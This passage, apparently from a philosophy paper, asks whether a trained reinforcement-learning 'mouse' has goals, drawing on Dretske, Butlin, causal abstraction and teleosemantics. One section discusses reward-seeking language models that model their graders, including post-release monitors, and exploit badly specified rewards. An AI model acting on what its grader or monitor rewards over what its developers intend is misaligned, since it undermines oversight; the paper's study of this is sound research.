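But so many properties program for behaviour that programming alone cannot settle the dispute about wide goals. If being after cheese ensures that some state will turn the policy towards the cheese, then so does being after cheese and having been trained on a Tuesday. The natural reason for calling the day irrelevant is that the policy would have turned the same way had it been trained on another day. By that reasoning, the difference between cheese and lookalike wax is irrelevant too. The tendency to approach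 things that look or smell a certain way programs for the turn with the least irrelevant detail.

Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, doubts that properties defined by their typical causes and effects are causally relevant. Her example is the property of being a "letter-maker". Something is a letter-maker if it is in a state that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause and that typically makes a letter appear on her screen. Her cat is a letter-maker while standing on the "k" key. A "k" appears, and it might not have appeared if the cat had not been a letter-maker. Beebee thinks that calling both the paw on the key and the cat's being a letter-maker causally relevant would count the same cause twice. If being "after cheese" just means being in a state that typically leads to cheese, it seems to be a property of this kind.

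She is not alarmed by this, because such properties can still explain things and be useful to know about, and the mental events that have them can still be causes. Jackson and Pettit would call the goal causally relevant and Beebee would not, but on both views the goal itself does not produce the turn. In a program explanation, then, the goal helps explain the turn but is not efficacious. Whether this is a loss depends on whether efficacy is more than what we would learn by changing things and watching the results.

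### Intervening on a goal

On James Woodward's interventionist account, X is causally relevant to Y if, roughly, some possible intervention on X would change Y while we hold other suitable variables fixed. The intervention must change X from outside and affect Y only through X. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle by hand does not change the weather, so the reading isn't a cause of the storm. The account doesn't require a cause to physically push its effect, and it allows causes at several levels.

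Michael Rescorla applies interventionism to psychology, where some experiments come close to changing a mental state in this way. Our visual system tends to assume that light comes from above, which affects whether a shaded shape looks like a bump or a dent. Wendy Adams and colleagues changed this assumption by letting people touch shapes that fitted a different light direction, which changed how they saw other shapes. The assumption has content, namely where the light comes from, and psychologists can use that content to predict how perception will change.

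In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla uses the same theory to argue that content can be causally relevant to what a computer does. He rejects the common view that computation manipulates symbols according to their form alone. If we change a stored 7 to a 9 in a simple adding machine, we change what the stored state represents, and the total goes up by two. One objection is that we also changed the symbol. If we had kept the symbol "10" and changed only its meaning, from ten in decimal to two in binary, the circuit would have behaved as before. This objection rests on the assumption that we can always describe the machine's states apart from what they mean, which is why Rescorla's rejection of the formal view matters. That assumption is doubtful for some psychological states, but it is hard to deny for a trained policy, because we can list every weight and activation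 without saying what any of them is about.

An engineer can try to change a policy's wide goal, which depends partly on its environment, while holding its inner state fixed. Depending on which theory of content is right, she could do this by moving a copy to the wax maze or by training a duplicate on wax, but neither would change which way it turns. If she instead retrains the policy on water, it will turn towards the blue square, but this also changes its weights. The critic will say that retraining affects the movement through the weights, separately from the goal, and so is not a clean intervention on the goal.

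This sort of criticism has a standard answer when one property determines another. We cannot make Sophie's patch stop being red and keep its exact shade, so it would be unreasonable to demand that we hold the shade fixed. Woodward revised his definition of an intervention in 2015 to deal with models whose variables are not independent. This answer works for a goal that is determined by what is inside the policy, but not fully for a wide goal, because a wide goal can change while everything inside stays the same. We can then hold the inner state fixed while we change the goal, and when we do, the movement doesn't change.

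Whether the goal counts as a cause depends on which variables we include. If a model contains only the policy's goal (cheese, water or wax) and its turn, the goal is a cause, because some change in the goal changes the turn. If we divide the goal into what the policy seeks by look or smell and what those things are made of, only the first part makes a difference to the turn. The second model is more informative, since we can use it to identify which changes to the goal will matter. But the first model is not false, and someone who has only training records may be unable to use the second.

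### Causal abstraction

In neural networks, researchers can state precisely what it takes for a simple model of this kind to be true of a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables with a rule that calculates each one from others. To intervene on a variable, we replace its rule, for instance with a fixed value, and run the model again. Let L be a detailed model of a network and H a simpler model of the algorithm that it supposedly carries out. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions. H is an abstraction of L in their most general sense if, for every permitted intervention i,

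τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we get the same answer as if we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it.

In their example, a network sees two pairs of pictures and has to answer "yes" if the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B₁), whether the second pair matches (B₂), and whether these two answers agree. In a small network that they built by hand, the second pair is given as two numbers, x₃ and x₄, and two units calculate max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). These values are equal exactly when the pictures match, so together the units play the role of B₂. To test this, we can run the network on a matching second pair, record the two units' values, and insert them during a run in which the first pair matches and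 the second doesn't. The output should change from "no" to "yes", as it would if we changed B₂ in the algorithm.

In a network that had learned the task through training, researchers could not find groups of units that matched the algorithm's variables. They found the match after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to a direction across many units. The same approach is useful for comparing the twenty policies. A simple model might have one variable for the target's location and another for the move. Each cheese-trained policy could fit this model under its own translation from activations to variables, even though no two policies encode the variables in the same way. That would be evidence of a common structure that is more specific than a shared training history and less specific than any set of activations.

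If we allow any translation, however, the claim becomes almost empty. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and others (2025) that a network which solves a task can be translated into any algorithm for that task, under modest assumptions (roughly, that the network is large enough and little information is lost between its layers). Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that all these translations identify ways of controlling the network. But they think a good explanation should also let us predict what the system will do with new inputs. A translation fitted to yellow cheese in one maze, for example, would have to keep working when we moved the walls or changed the lighting. This requirement favours translations that stay close to how the network works, and many researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations.

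Causal abstraction gives a good answer to the threat from below, because the simple model and the detailed one can both be true of the same network, and interventions can test how they are related. It helps less with the threat from within, because Geiger and colleagues assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have content, and use a variable's place between them to work out what it represents. For example, the variable B₂ is about matching faces because x₃ and x₄ are about faces. Similarly, the mouse's target variable will represent cheese if we label the input "cheese on the left", and yellow if we label it "yellow on the left". The equation holds under both labels, for the same network and the same interventions.

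Testing an agent on new inputs does not settle what its target variable represents. Geiger and colleagues require that a representation carry information about something, that the system use this information, and that the representation be capable of error. But when a colour-seeking mouse walks to a yellow sponge, these requirements don't tell us whether its target variable correctly represents the sponge as yellow or misrepresents it as cheese.

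## Reward as the cause of how an agent is built

Tests on a finished network don't show how it got its weights. During training, reaching the cheese produced the reward that changed the mouse's weights, even though the cheese may make no difference to the mouse's next turn now. Fred Dretske built a theory of mental causation on facts of this kind in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He argued that what an inner state indicates about the world can explain why that state came to control a movement, even if a biologist can explain how it produces the movement now without mentioning the world.

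### Triggering and structuring causes

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain Dretske's main distinction with a story about a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and runs the motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that sets off the movement. The structuring cause is the friend's wiring, which made the system such that this trigger produces this movement. It explains why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace or the doorbell. The friend may have wired it that way to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the programming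 are structuring causes.

Dretske takes behaviour to be the whole process in which an inner state C causes a movement M, so someone who asks "Why did the rat press the lever?" could be asking about either of two kinds of cause. They may want to know what set the process off, such as a light in the cage, or why C leads to pressing and not to some other movement. Dretske thinks an animal's reasons are part of the answer to the second question.

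To explain how, Dretske uses two further notions, indication and representation. One state indicates another if the two are strongly correlated. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate that the year was wet. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) gives the strict version, in which the indicator makes the other state certain, given fixed background conditions. Because a representation can be wrong and an indicator in this strict sense cannot, Dretske adds that a state represents something only if it has the function of indicating it. The state acquires this function when it comes to control a movement because of what it indicates.

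Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Dretske's account to a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some of them, and because they taste good, a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. If the state had not been correlated with red pellets, pecking when in that state would not have brought food, and the connection would not have formed. On Dretske's account, the state now represents red pellets, and it causes the pecking partly because it represents them.

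The neurobiology available in 1989 fitted this picture fairly well. Lockery and Stich describe experiments on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. After researchers paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal, but an unpaired neuron did not. The change was in the connection between the sensory and motor neurons. These slugs received the shock whatever they did, whereas the bird's food depended on its pecking. Lockery and Stich think this difference doesn't matter to Dretske. In both cases, the state that gains control of the movement is the one that indicates the relevant event.

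### Desire as a readiness to learn

The bird also pecks because it wants food. As Ludwig explains, Dretske identifies a "pure desire" for something with a tendency to form connections that lead to it. A bird has a pure desire for food if getting food after a movement strengthens the connection between that movement and whatever state the bird was in. The visual state therefore came to control the pecking both because it indicated pellets and because the bird wanted food.

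In our simulated mouse, this tendency belongs to the training algorithm and the reward function, which are outside the policy. The bird has the corresponding machinery in its own body. If an engineer stops the training, nothing can reinforce the mouse's movements, so by Dretske's definition it no longer has a pure desire for cheese, even though it still walks to cheese.

The mouse's reward function can read the state of the maze directly, which helps the view that the mouse's goal is cheese. The function can return 1 for cheese and 0 for an imitation that the mouse can't tell apart from it, so cheese itself, and not only its look or taste, can be among the causes of the mouse's weights. An animal's tendency to learn, Ludwig points out, responds only to stimuli that reach its body, so anything that tasted exactly like a pellet would reinforce the bird's pecking equally well.

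But a mouse rewarded for wax among lumps of yellow wax would also end up with the same weights. Training produced those weights because yellow things earned reward. If reward had come equally often with and without yellow, training would not have taught the mouse to approach yellow.

### A reward two steps away

Dretske's examples have a single movement followed by a reward, but many goals take several steps. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how a reward can shape a step that it never directly follows. The agent stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, which estimates the discounted sum of the rewards to come. After each step, the algorithm changes this value by

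α [R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate, R is the reward just received, γ is the discount, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state. The expression in brackets is the temporal difference error. It compares what the agent expected from the step with what it got plus what it now expects.

Suppose the mouse comes to a fork where going left leads to a second fork, and going left again leads to cheese and a reward of 1. Every other route brings no reward. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and all the values start at 0. On the first pass the mouse happens to go left twice. The first step brings no reward and leads to a fork where every value is still 0, so its value stays at 0. The second step brings the reward and ends the pass, so its value becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

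On the second pass, the mouse happens to go left at the first fork again. Going left at the next fork is now worth 0.5, so the first step's value becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. The second step's value rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The first step has gained value although no reward came straight after it. With enough passes, the two values would approach 0.9 and 1.

If we had put the cheese at the end of the right-hand route before training, and the mouse had happened to go right, the steps to the right would have these values and the steps to the left would still be worth 0. The mouse would then go right at the first fork. So moving the reward before training changes the mouse's later behaviour. But if we freeze the values after two passes to the left and then remove the reward, the mouse still goes left every time we run it, because 0.225 and 0.75 are greater than 0.

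Removing the reward while the mouse is still learning has a less obvious result.

| Pass | Reward at the end | Value of first step | Value of second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.188 |

On the first pass without reward, the value of the first step doubles, because the algorithm is still passing back credit from the earlier rewards. It starts to fall only afterwards. So even while the agent is still learning, the mouse's choice at the first fork depends on rewards it has already received, and the absence of cheese affects that choice only after a delay.

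### Reward and policy in a causal graph

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, draw the same contrast with causal graphs, and their simplest example also has a mouse and some cheese. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the square it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so right is the better choice.

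An ordinary causal graph of this situation has an arrow from D to X and another from X to U. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" variable for each of the three. The mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule, or policy. The mechanism for X is the slipperiness of the ice. The mechanism for U, which serves as the reward function, determines how utility depends on the mouse's position. Here, that is how likely the cheese is to be on each side.

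Suppose we make the cheese nine times as likely to be on the left as on the right. If the mouse can learn about the change over many trials, it switches to going left and finds the cheese 70% of the time. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for utility to the policy. If we instead make the change after the mouse has settled on its policy, it keeps going right and finds the cheese only 30% of the time. Kenton and colleagues call the first kind of change a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention. Moving the reward before Q-learning is a pre-policy intervention, while removing it after the values are frozen is a post-policy intervention.

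We can also use the graph to distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If we make finding the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting its policy to how slippery the ice is, so it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because that policy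 no longer adapts. By the same test, a policy with a memory might still count if it could notice during a run that the ice had changed and adjust its moves.

If we treat the mouse and its training as one system, we can also test whether that system is directed at cheese or at yellow, which was impossible at the fork. We replace the yellow cheese with a white mozzarella and a yellow sponge, and let training continue. The policy goes to the sponge at first, but if it sometimes tries the mozzarella, it will learn to go there instead. The larger system is therefore directed at cheese. The argument from duplicates does not apply to this system, because the reward function is now part of it, so a system that rewards wax is not a duplicate. But this gives the goal a causal role only by assigning it to something larger than the mouse. The frozen policy, which is what turns left at the fork, will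 go to the sponge every time.

### Which trained systems have goals

Butlin agrees that a system's history matters to whether it is an agent, but thinks that Dretske's account counts too many systems as agents. The account requires that an inner state be correlated with a feature of the environment, and that the system learn, partly because of this correlation, to produce a certain output when in that state. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, meets these conditions. It learned to sort images into a thousand categories by supervised learning, in which the training algorithm compares each output with a correct answer and adjusts the weights. Some pattern of activation in the network is correlated with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training preserved the weights through which the pattern produces the answer "panda". But AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything.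 It has a function, but that isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart has a function too and isn't one.

Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value. Its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training could not have taken account of such an effect. A reinforcement learner's outputs change its later inputs, and the reward doesn't indicate which output would have been correct. To do well, the learner has to learn which steps lead to states where more reward is available. Butlin therefore counts a system as an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively as a result of learning, and this process is sensitive to how its outputs contribute to success over a whole episode. The mouse's first step to the left meets this requirement because its value of 0.225 comes only from what it leads to.

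This sensitivity can take different forms. In Q-learning, the algorithm passes credit back from each step to the previous one. A model-based system learns what each action leads to and looks ahead before choosing. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays whole episodes and averages the total reward that followed each action, without representing which states came in between. Butlin counts all three as agents. He excludes planners that receive a complete model of the environment from a programmer, because they don't learn. He also generally excludes systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change what they face next.

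Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about frozen systems. He counts an output as an action if it comes from the right kind of learning, so a mouse with fixed weights is still an agent. A mouse that has just started training isn't an agent yet, but it gradually becomes one as learning explains more of what it does. The disagreement is mostly over the word "agent", which *Discovering Agents* defines by what a system would do if things changed, and Butlin defines by how the system came to act as it does.

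Suppose we record what the trained mouse does in every state, then use supervised learning to train another network to copy it. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, although it makes the same moves, because its training compared each output with a recorded answer and ignored consequences. In his view, talk of instrumental value would be only a gloss on the copy's behaviour. He may be right about agency, but reward is still a cause of what the copy does. If we had moved the reward before training the original mouse, the recordings would have been different and so would the copy. Butlin accepts that instrumental value explains the copy's behaviour through the origin of its training data, but denies that this indirect route is enough to give it goals.

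In 2022 Butlin also denied agency to language models that had only learned to predict the next word, such as GPT-3. When such a model writes text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. During training, however, its predictions did not affect the text that followed, so it could not have learned to choose one word for the sake of later ones. He allowed that a chatbot able to predict people's replies could act instrumentally if it could also evaluate where the conversation might go.

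Later training supplies much of what Butlin found missing. He mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that its developers improved by reinforcement learning from people's judgments of its answers. When the reward is for a whole answer, training can favour an early word because of what it makes possible later. The case is clearer for models trained on agentic tasks, in which they might run a program, read the result and decide what to do next. Their outputs affect their later inputs, and a grader can reward the whole episode. By Butlin's criterion, such a model is an agent to the extent that this training explains what it does. Much of its behaviour may still come from learning to predict text, so it could perform actions in some contexts and merely continue a text in others.

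### Whether the agent is after reward

Some researchers argue that an agent need not want reward, even if reward explains why it behaves as it does. Alex Turner's 2022 essay is a prominent statement of this view. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites him for the point that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about the process that assigns reward or having any concept of it. Our Q-learning mouse is not the best example, because its values are estimates of future reward. A better example is a policy that outputs only a score for each move, as many do. Reward changed the weights of such a policy too, but nothing in them has to represent reward.

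Defenders of this view often compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people try to leave as many as possible. If they did, sperm and egg donation would be far more popular. People want other things, such as families and sex, that used to go with having descendants. Training may likewise produce an agent that wants whatever went with reward in training. In Dretske's terms, something can be a structuring cause of behaviour without being what the behaviour is for. The friend who wired the thermostat to the garage door as a joke explains why the door opens, but amusing people isn't the thermostat's goal.

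Another argument for the same conclusion is that a policy can't pursue reward because only the training algorithm has access to it. This doesn't seem to follow, because people can pursue things they have no sure way of identifying, such as water in Putnam's story. If a lack of access ruled out a goal, it would also rule out cheese as a goal for a mouse that detects only yellow, but Rajcic and Søgaard's dispute with the sceptic is about whether the mouse can have that goal.

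Critics of the view reply that textbooks are not confused when they say that an agent maximises reward. They read the statement as describing a division of labour between the researchers who design the reward function and the algorithm that looks for a policy with a high score. They also point out that "reward" has several meanings. In some work on animals, it means the things an animal values, such as food, with numbers for how much it values them. In that sense, an animal quite plausibly tries to get as much reward as it can over time. This is less plausible if "reward" means a signal in the brain or a number that a training algorithm uses. So part of the dispute is about whether "reward" means the cheese or the 1 that the reward function returns when the mouse reaches the cheese.

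A more serious reply is that seeking reward might be a good way of getting it. A model that trains on thousands of tasks, each with its own grader, will often score well if it works out what the grader rewards. Training could then strengthen this habit more than any interest in the tasks themselves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor after release. An "intent-aligned" model instead acts on what the developer intends. The two kinds of model behave alike if they believe that the grader rewards exactly what the developer intends. Researchers can tell them apart by giving a model reason to believe that what the grader rewards differs from what the developer intends,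 and seeing which one it acts on.

The reward-seeker and the intent-aligned model earn the same reward whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends, so reward on those tasks cannot favour one motive over the other. Which motive develops must depend on other things, such as which concepts the model already had and how easily training could connect them to its outputs. The paper also warns against treating reward-seeking as a trait that a model either has or lacks. A model may try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but think about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training, so researchers have to measure reward-seeking for a particular range of inputs.

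Even a reward-seeker's behaviour does not require any actual reward at the time. Its choice depends on its belief about the grader, so it would make the same choice if someone had switched the grader off without its knowledge. The example shows that reward can be both the structuring cause of an agent's behaviour and the agent's goal, but whether reward is the goal also depends on the agent's inner states.

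Researchers can easily assume this additional fact on too little evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning tends to produce unwanted behaviour when the reward function doesn't fully specify what the designers want, and that researchers have found the same problem in language models. But the paper also compares recent studies of "scheming" AI with attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s, when researchers were too ready to find human abilities in their animals. If an agent exploits a badly written reward function, we learn that training rewarded the exploit, but we still need evidence that the agent has a concept of reward or wants any.

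### Objections to Dretske

Daniel Dennett asked why learning must establish the connection between an inner state and a movement, when evolution or a designer could also do so. Butlin answers that Dretske would otherwise have to count thermostats as agents, along with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin admits that this isn't a full justification. Dretske applied the requirement so strictly that he wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. This view seems odd when applied to a network that learns.

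Dennett seems to be right about causes. If an engineer who knew that yellow things were cheese had typed the values 0.225 and 0.75 into the mouse's table, the correlation between yellow and cheese would still help explain why the mouse goes left, but through the engineer's beliefs. Learning may matter to whether the goal is the mouse's own, but it isn't the only way for the environment to shape a policy.

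Jaegwon Kim, in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, places Dretske's project in the tradition of Davidson, who held that reasons explain behaviour by causing it. Kim's general worry about physical causes can also be raised about training, which is as physical as walking. Each change in the mouse's values follows from a few numbers by a fixed rule, and none of these numbers is the correlation between yellow and cheese. In two passes, the algorithm processed two rewards and nothing else. The best answer is that the correlation consists of such events, so it doesn't compete with them. We can also test its relevance by intervening. If we hand out the same number of rewards at random, the mouse will not reliably learn to go to yellow. Changing the correlation during training therefore affects the mouse's movement at the fork, whereas swapping the cheese there for lookalike wax did not.

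A more common complaint, which Figdor describes as widespread in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), is that Dretske explained why a type of state causes one type of movement rather than another, but not how the content of a state matters each time it causes a particular movement. For the mouse, the complaint would be that its training explains why yellow on the left generally leads to a left turn, but not what its goal contributed to the turn it made at four o'clock this afternoon. Figdor thinks that Dretske's own non-reductive view of behaviour can be extended to mental states to meet the objection. *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions* suggests more modestly that mental and physical explanations may complement each other, as structuring and triggering explanations do.

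The complaint is partly mistaken. A structuring cause is also a cause of each movement because, as Ludwig says, it brings about a condition that the movement requires. The rewards in training caused the weights, and the weights helped cause this afternoon's turn. Although we can predict the turn from just the weights and the present observation, the rewards can still be a cause of it, because they affected it through the weights. Yablo's point about intermediate steps therefore supports counting the rewards as a cause, though it did not support counting the wide goal as one, because that goal did not produce the mouse's tendency to look for yellow.

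When we say that the mouse turned left because it was after cheese, though, we usually seem to be talking about the mouse as it is now. Ludwig makes a similar point about people. When we ask why someone opened a window, we don't think we are asking about their childhood, and we would accept the same answer if we believed that they had come into existence five minutes ago. How much weight to give cases of agents without a past is a question for theories of content. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske wanted reasons to be among the causes of behaviour. In a 1999 paper, *Mental Causation*, he accepted that meaning depends on things outside the agent and that causation depends on what is inside it. He avoided the conclusion that meaning does not help explain behaviour by denying that reasons must cause the behaviour they explain. On that later view, "it was after cheese" could be a good explanation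 of the turn without naming one of its causes.

One of Ludwig's two further objections concerns what he calls the plasticity of behaviour. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you may do nothing, insult them back or start planning their downfall, depending on what else you believe and want. But on Dretske's account a belief gets its content by coming to control a certain kind of movement, so its content can't explain the many different things the belief causes later. This is a problem for an agent that plans, though not for the Q-learning mouse, whose table links each state to fixed values for its moves. If a model-based mouse learns that the left-hand path is now blocked, the state that used to send it left will send it right. Training may still explain why such a mouse uses its map of the maze in planning, but we can't explain each new route by past rewards for taking it.

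The other objection is that content arises too late to explain the wiring. A state has the function of indicating cheese only once it controls a movement because it indicated cheese. By then the wiring is already in place, and the earlier correlation between the state and cheese explains it. One could still cite the content because it points to that correlation, but Ludwig replies that we might as well cite the correlation directly. The Q-learning example supports him, since the update rule uses the reward and the stored values, and would give the same result whether or not a state had acquired a function on an earlier pass.

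This objection seems correct, but it counts more against Dretske's theory of reasons than against the claim that the environment helps cause what the mouse does. The correlation between yellow and cheese did help cause the wiring, but Dretske hasn't shown that this correlation is the same thing as the goal. Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that it can't be. On their reading, Dretske has to distinguish meanings very finely, and the real structuring causes of behaviour are quite different from the facts about meaning that he needs. Our mouse's training gives this some support, because the same events connected the left turn with yellow, with cheese and with whatever made the reward function return 1.

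## What a goal state is about, on theories that look to its history

The mouse's training linked its left turn to yellow, cheese and reward alike, so we need another way to decide which of these its goal is about. Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which what a state is about depends on its function. On most of these theories, its function depends on the past. Here, the relevant state is the one in the mouse's network that yellow on the left triggers and that raises the score for going left.

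### What a thing is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. The selected-effects theory explains the difference by history, defining a trait's function as whatever earlier traits of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes an influential version by Karen Neander, on which the effect must have contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors. The theory allows for malfunction. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier glands did so and selection favoured them for it. If a function were only what the gland is now disposed to do, the damaged gland would have lost its function and could not be failing at it.

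Philosophers of mind want their theories to allow for malfunction because they need to allow for mistakes. Suppose a state is about whatever causes it. Joan usually believes that there is a cat nearby because she sees one, but today a small fox produces the same belief. On this crude causal theory, her belief was about cats or small foxes all along, so it is true. On the same theory, a mouse that walks to a yellow sponge could never be wrong either. If the mouse's state has a function, however, the state can fail to perform that function.

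A simulated mouse has no ancestors, so the theory applies to it only if training can take the place of natural selection. Several of the theory's defenders count learning as a source of functions. Justin Garson argues that selection doesn't require anything to be copied, as long as a process keeps some things and discards others, as may happen with connections in a brain. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat the training of neural networks as selection. They note that mutations are random, whereas a training algorithm changes weights in the direction that reduces error. They think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes let us distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal. The difference is smaller for our mouse, which tries moves partly at random and keeps those that tended to precede reward.

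### Four theories and one mouse

Ruth Millikan treats a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, both shaped by evolution or learning to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and otherwise wasted energy, so the splash means there is danger here now. In general, a message is about whatever it had to correspond to on the past occasions that explain why the consumer exists.

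A frog's visual system sends a message of this kind to the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. That mechanism exists because it fed earlier frogs, and it fed them only when there was food in front of them. So for Millikan, the message is that there is frog food there. In our mouse, the consumer is whatever part of the network turns the state into a move. Its moves earned reward in training because there was cheese on the yellow squares, so the state is about cheese. In a living mouse, it would presumably be about food. Millikan also recognises messages that both describe and direct, and the mouse's state could be one of these, since it registers something on the left and also sends the mouse there.

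Neander holds that a state is about whatever its producer was selected for responding to. A producer responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. A frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving. It has never been sensitive to whether they are nutritious, so selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity. She concludes that the frog's state means that something small, dark and moving is there. Similarly, the mouse's state would mean that something yellow is there.

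Under a further condition, if selection favoured responding to a nearer cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, the state is about the more distant one. This prevents the frog's state from being about the light on its retina, and the mouse's from being about the colour values that reach it. In some simulated mazes, the condition may mean that the mouse's state is about cheese after all. Suppose the program stores "cheese" for a square and paints the square yellow because of that entry. The entry is then a cause of the mouse's state, and responding to yellow was arguably a means of responding to the entry. Neander could answer that the mouse isn't sensitive to cheese as such, because an entry for wax could have the same effect.

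David Papineau starts with desires, and holds that a desire is about the effect that past selection favoured it for producing. If the selection happened through learning, that effect was rewarding. But one desire has many such effects. My desire for food leads to movements, then eating, then the uptake of nutrients, and finally greater fitness. Papineau tries to single one out by taking the most immediate effect at the level of description where the desire is a part we don't analyse further. This is meant to exclude nutrients and fitness. It would probably also exclude the number that the reward function returns to the mouse, but it is less clear why it would favour reaching cheese over reaching something yellow.

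According to Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), an outcome must meet two conditions to be a system's function, except in cases of deliberate design. The system must produce the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions. Having produced it in the past must also help to explain why the system still does so, through natural selection, learning from feedback or, in an organism, survival. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both contribute to this process, but only getting the grape contributes directly. Our mouse reaches cheese from many squares by different routes, and reward for reaching cheese trained it to do so. For the states inside a system to have content, they must also stand in some relation to the world, such as correlation, that helps the system perform its function. The mouse's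 state correlated with cheese in training, and this explains how the mouse came to find the cheese.

| Theory | What decides the content | What the mouse's state is about | Is going to the sponge a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What had to be there for the state's consumer to succeed in training | Cheese (food, in a living mouse) | Yes |
| Neander | What training favoured the state for responding to | Yellow things | No |
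| Papineau | Which effect led training to favour the state | Reaching cheese, with reward as a close rival | Yes |
| Shea | Which outcome feedback stabilised, and which correlation helped to achieve it | Cheese | Yes |

Neander offers her theory only for perceptual states, so she could accept that the mouse sees something yellow without saying what it wants. Papineau doubted for years that the states of creatures without beliefs and desires have any determinate content, though he now has a theory that covers them. Even so, the table shows that Rajcic and Søgaard could agree with their sceptic about everything that happened in training and still disagree about the mouse's goal.

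### The frog and the fly

Jerry Fodor argued that history doesn't settle whether the frog's detector is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. Suppose that where frogs live, all flies are small, dark, moving things, and nothing else is. Snapping at one is then exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so we can describe the detector's function either way. This assumption is unrealistic for frogs, but the equivalent one holds in our mouse's training maze, where all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is.

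A second source of indeterminacy is that selection favours a trait for a whole series of effects. This would remain even if we added a few yellow sponges to the training maze, so that yellow and cheese no longer always went together. In one of Neander's examples, a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes lets them take up more oxygen, and so live on higher ground, eat better grass and survive longer. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. Similarly, training favoured the mouse's state because it responded to yellow and because this response led to cheese. If the yellow lumps hadn't been cheese, there would have been no reward, and if the cheese hadn't been yellow, this state wouldn't have led the mouse to it. We could confirm both statements from a complete record of training, but we still couldn't tell which of them fixes the state's content.

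Millikan and Neander each use a principle to select one answer, but critics find each answer implausible in some cases. Paul Pietroski imagines the kimu, colour-blind creatures, some of which have a mutation that produces an inner state in response to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about. But a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and it would happily join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there. Millikan accepts the result and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red.

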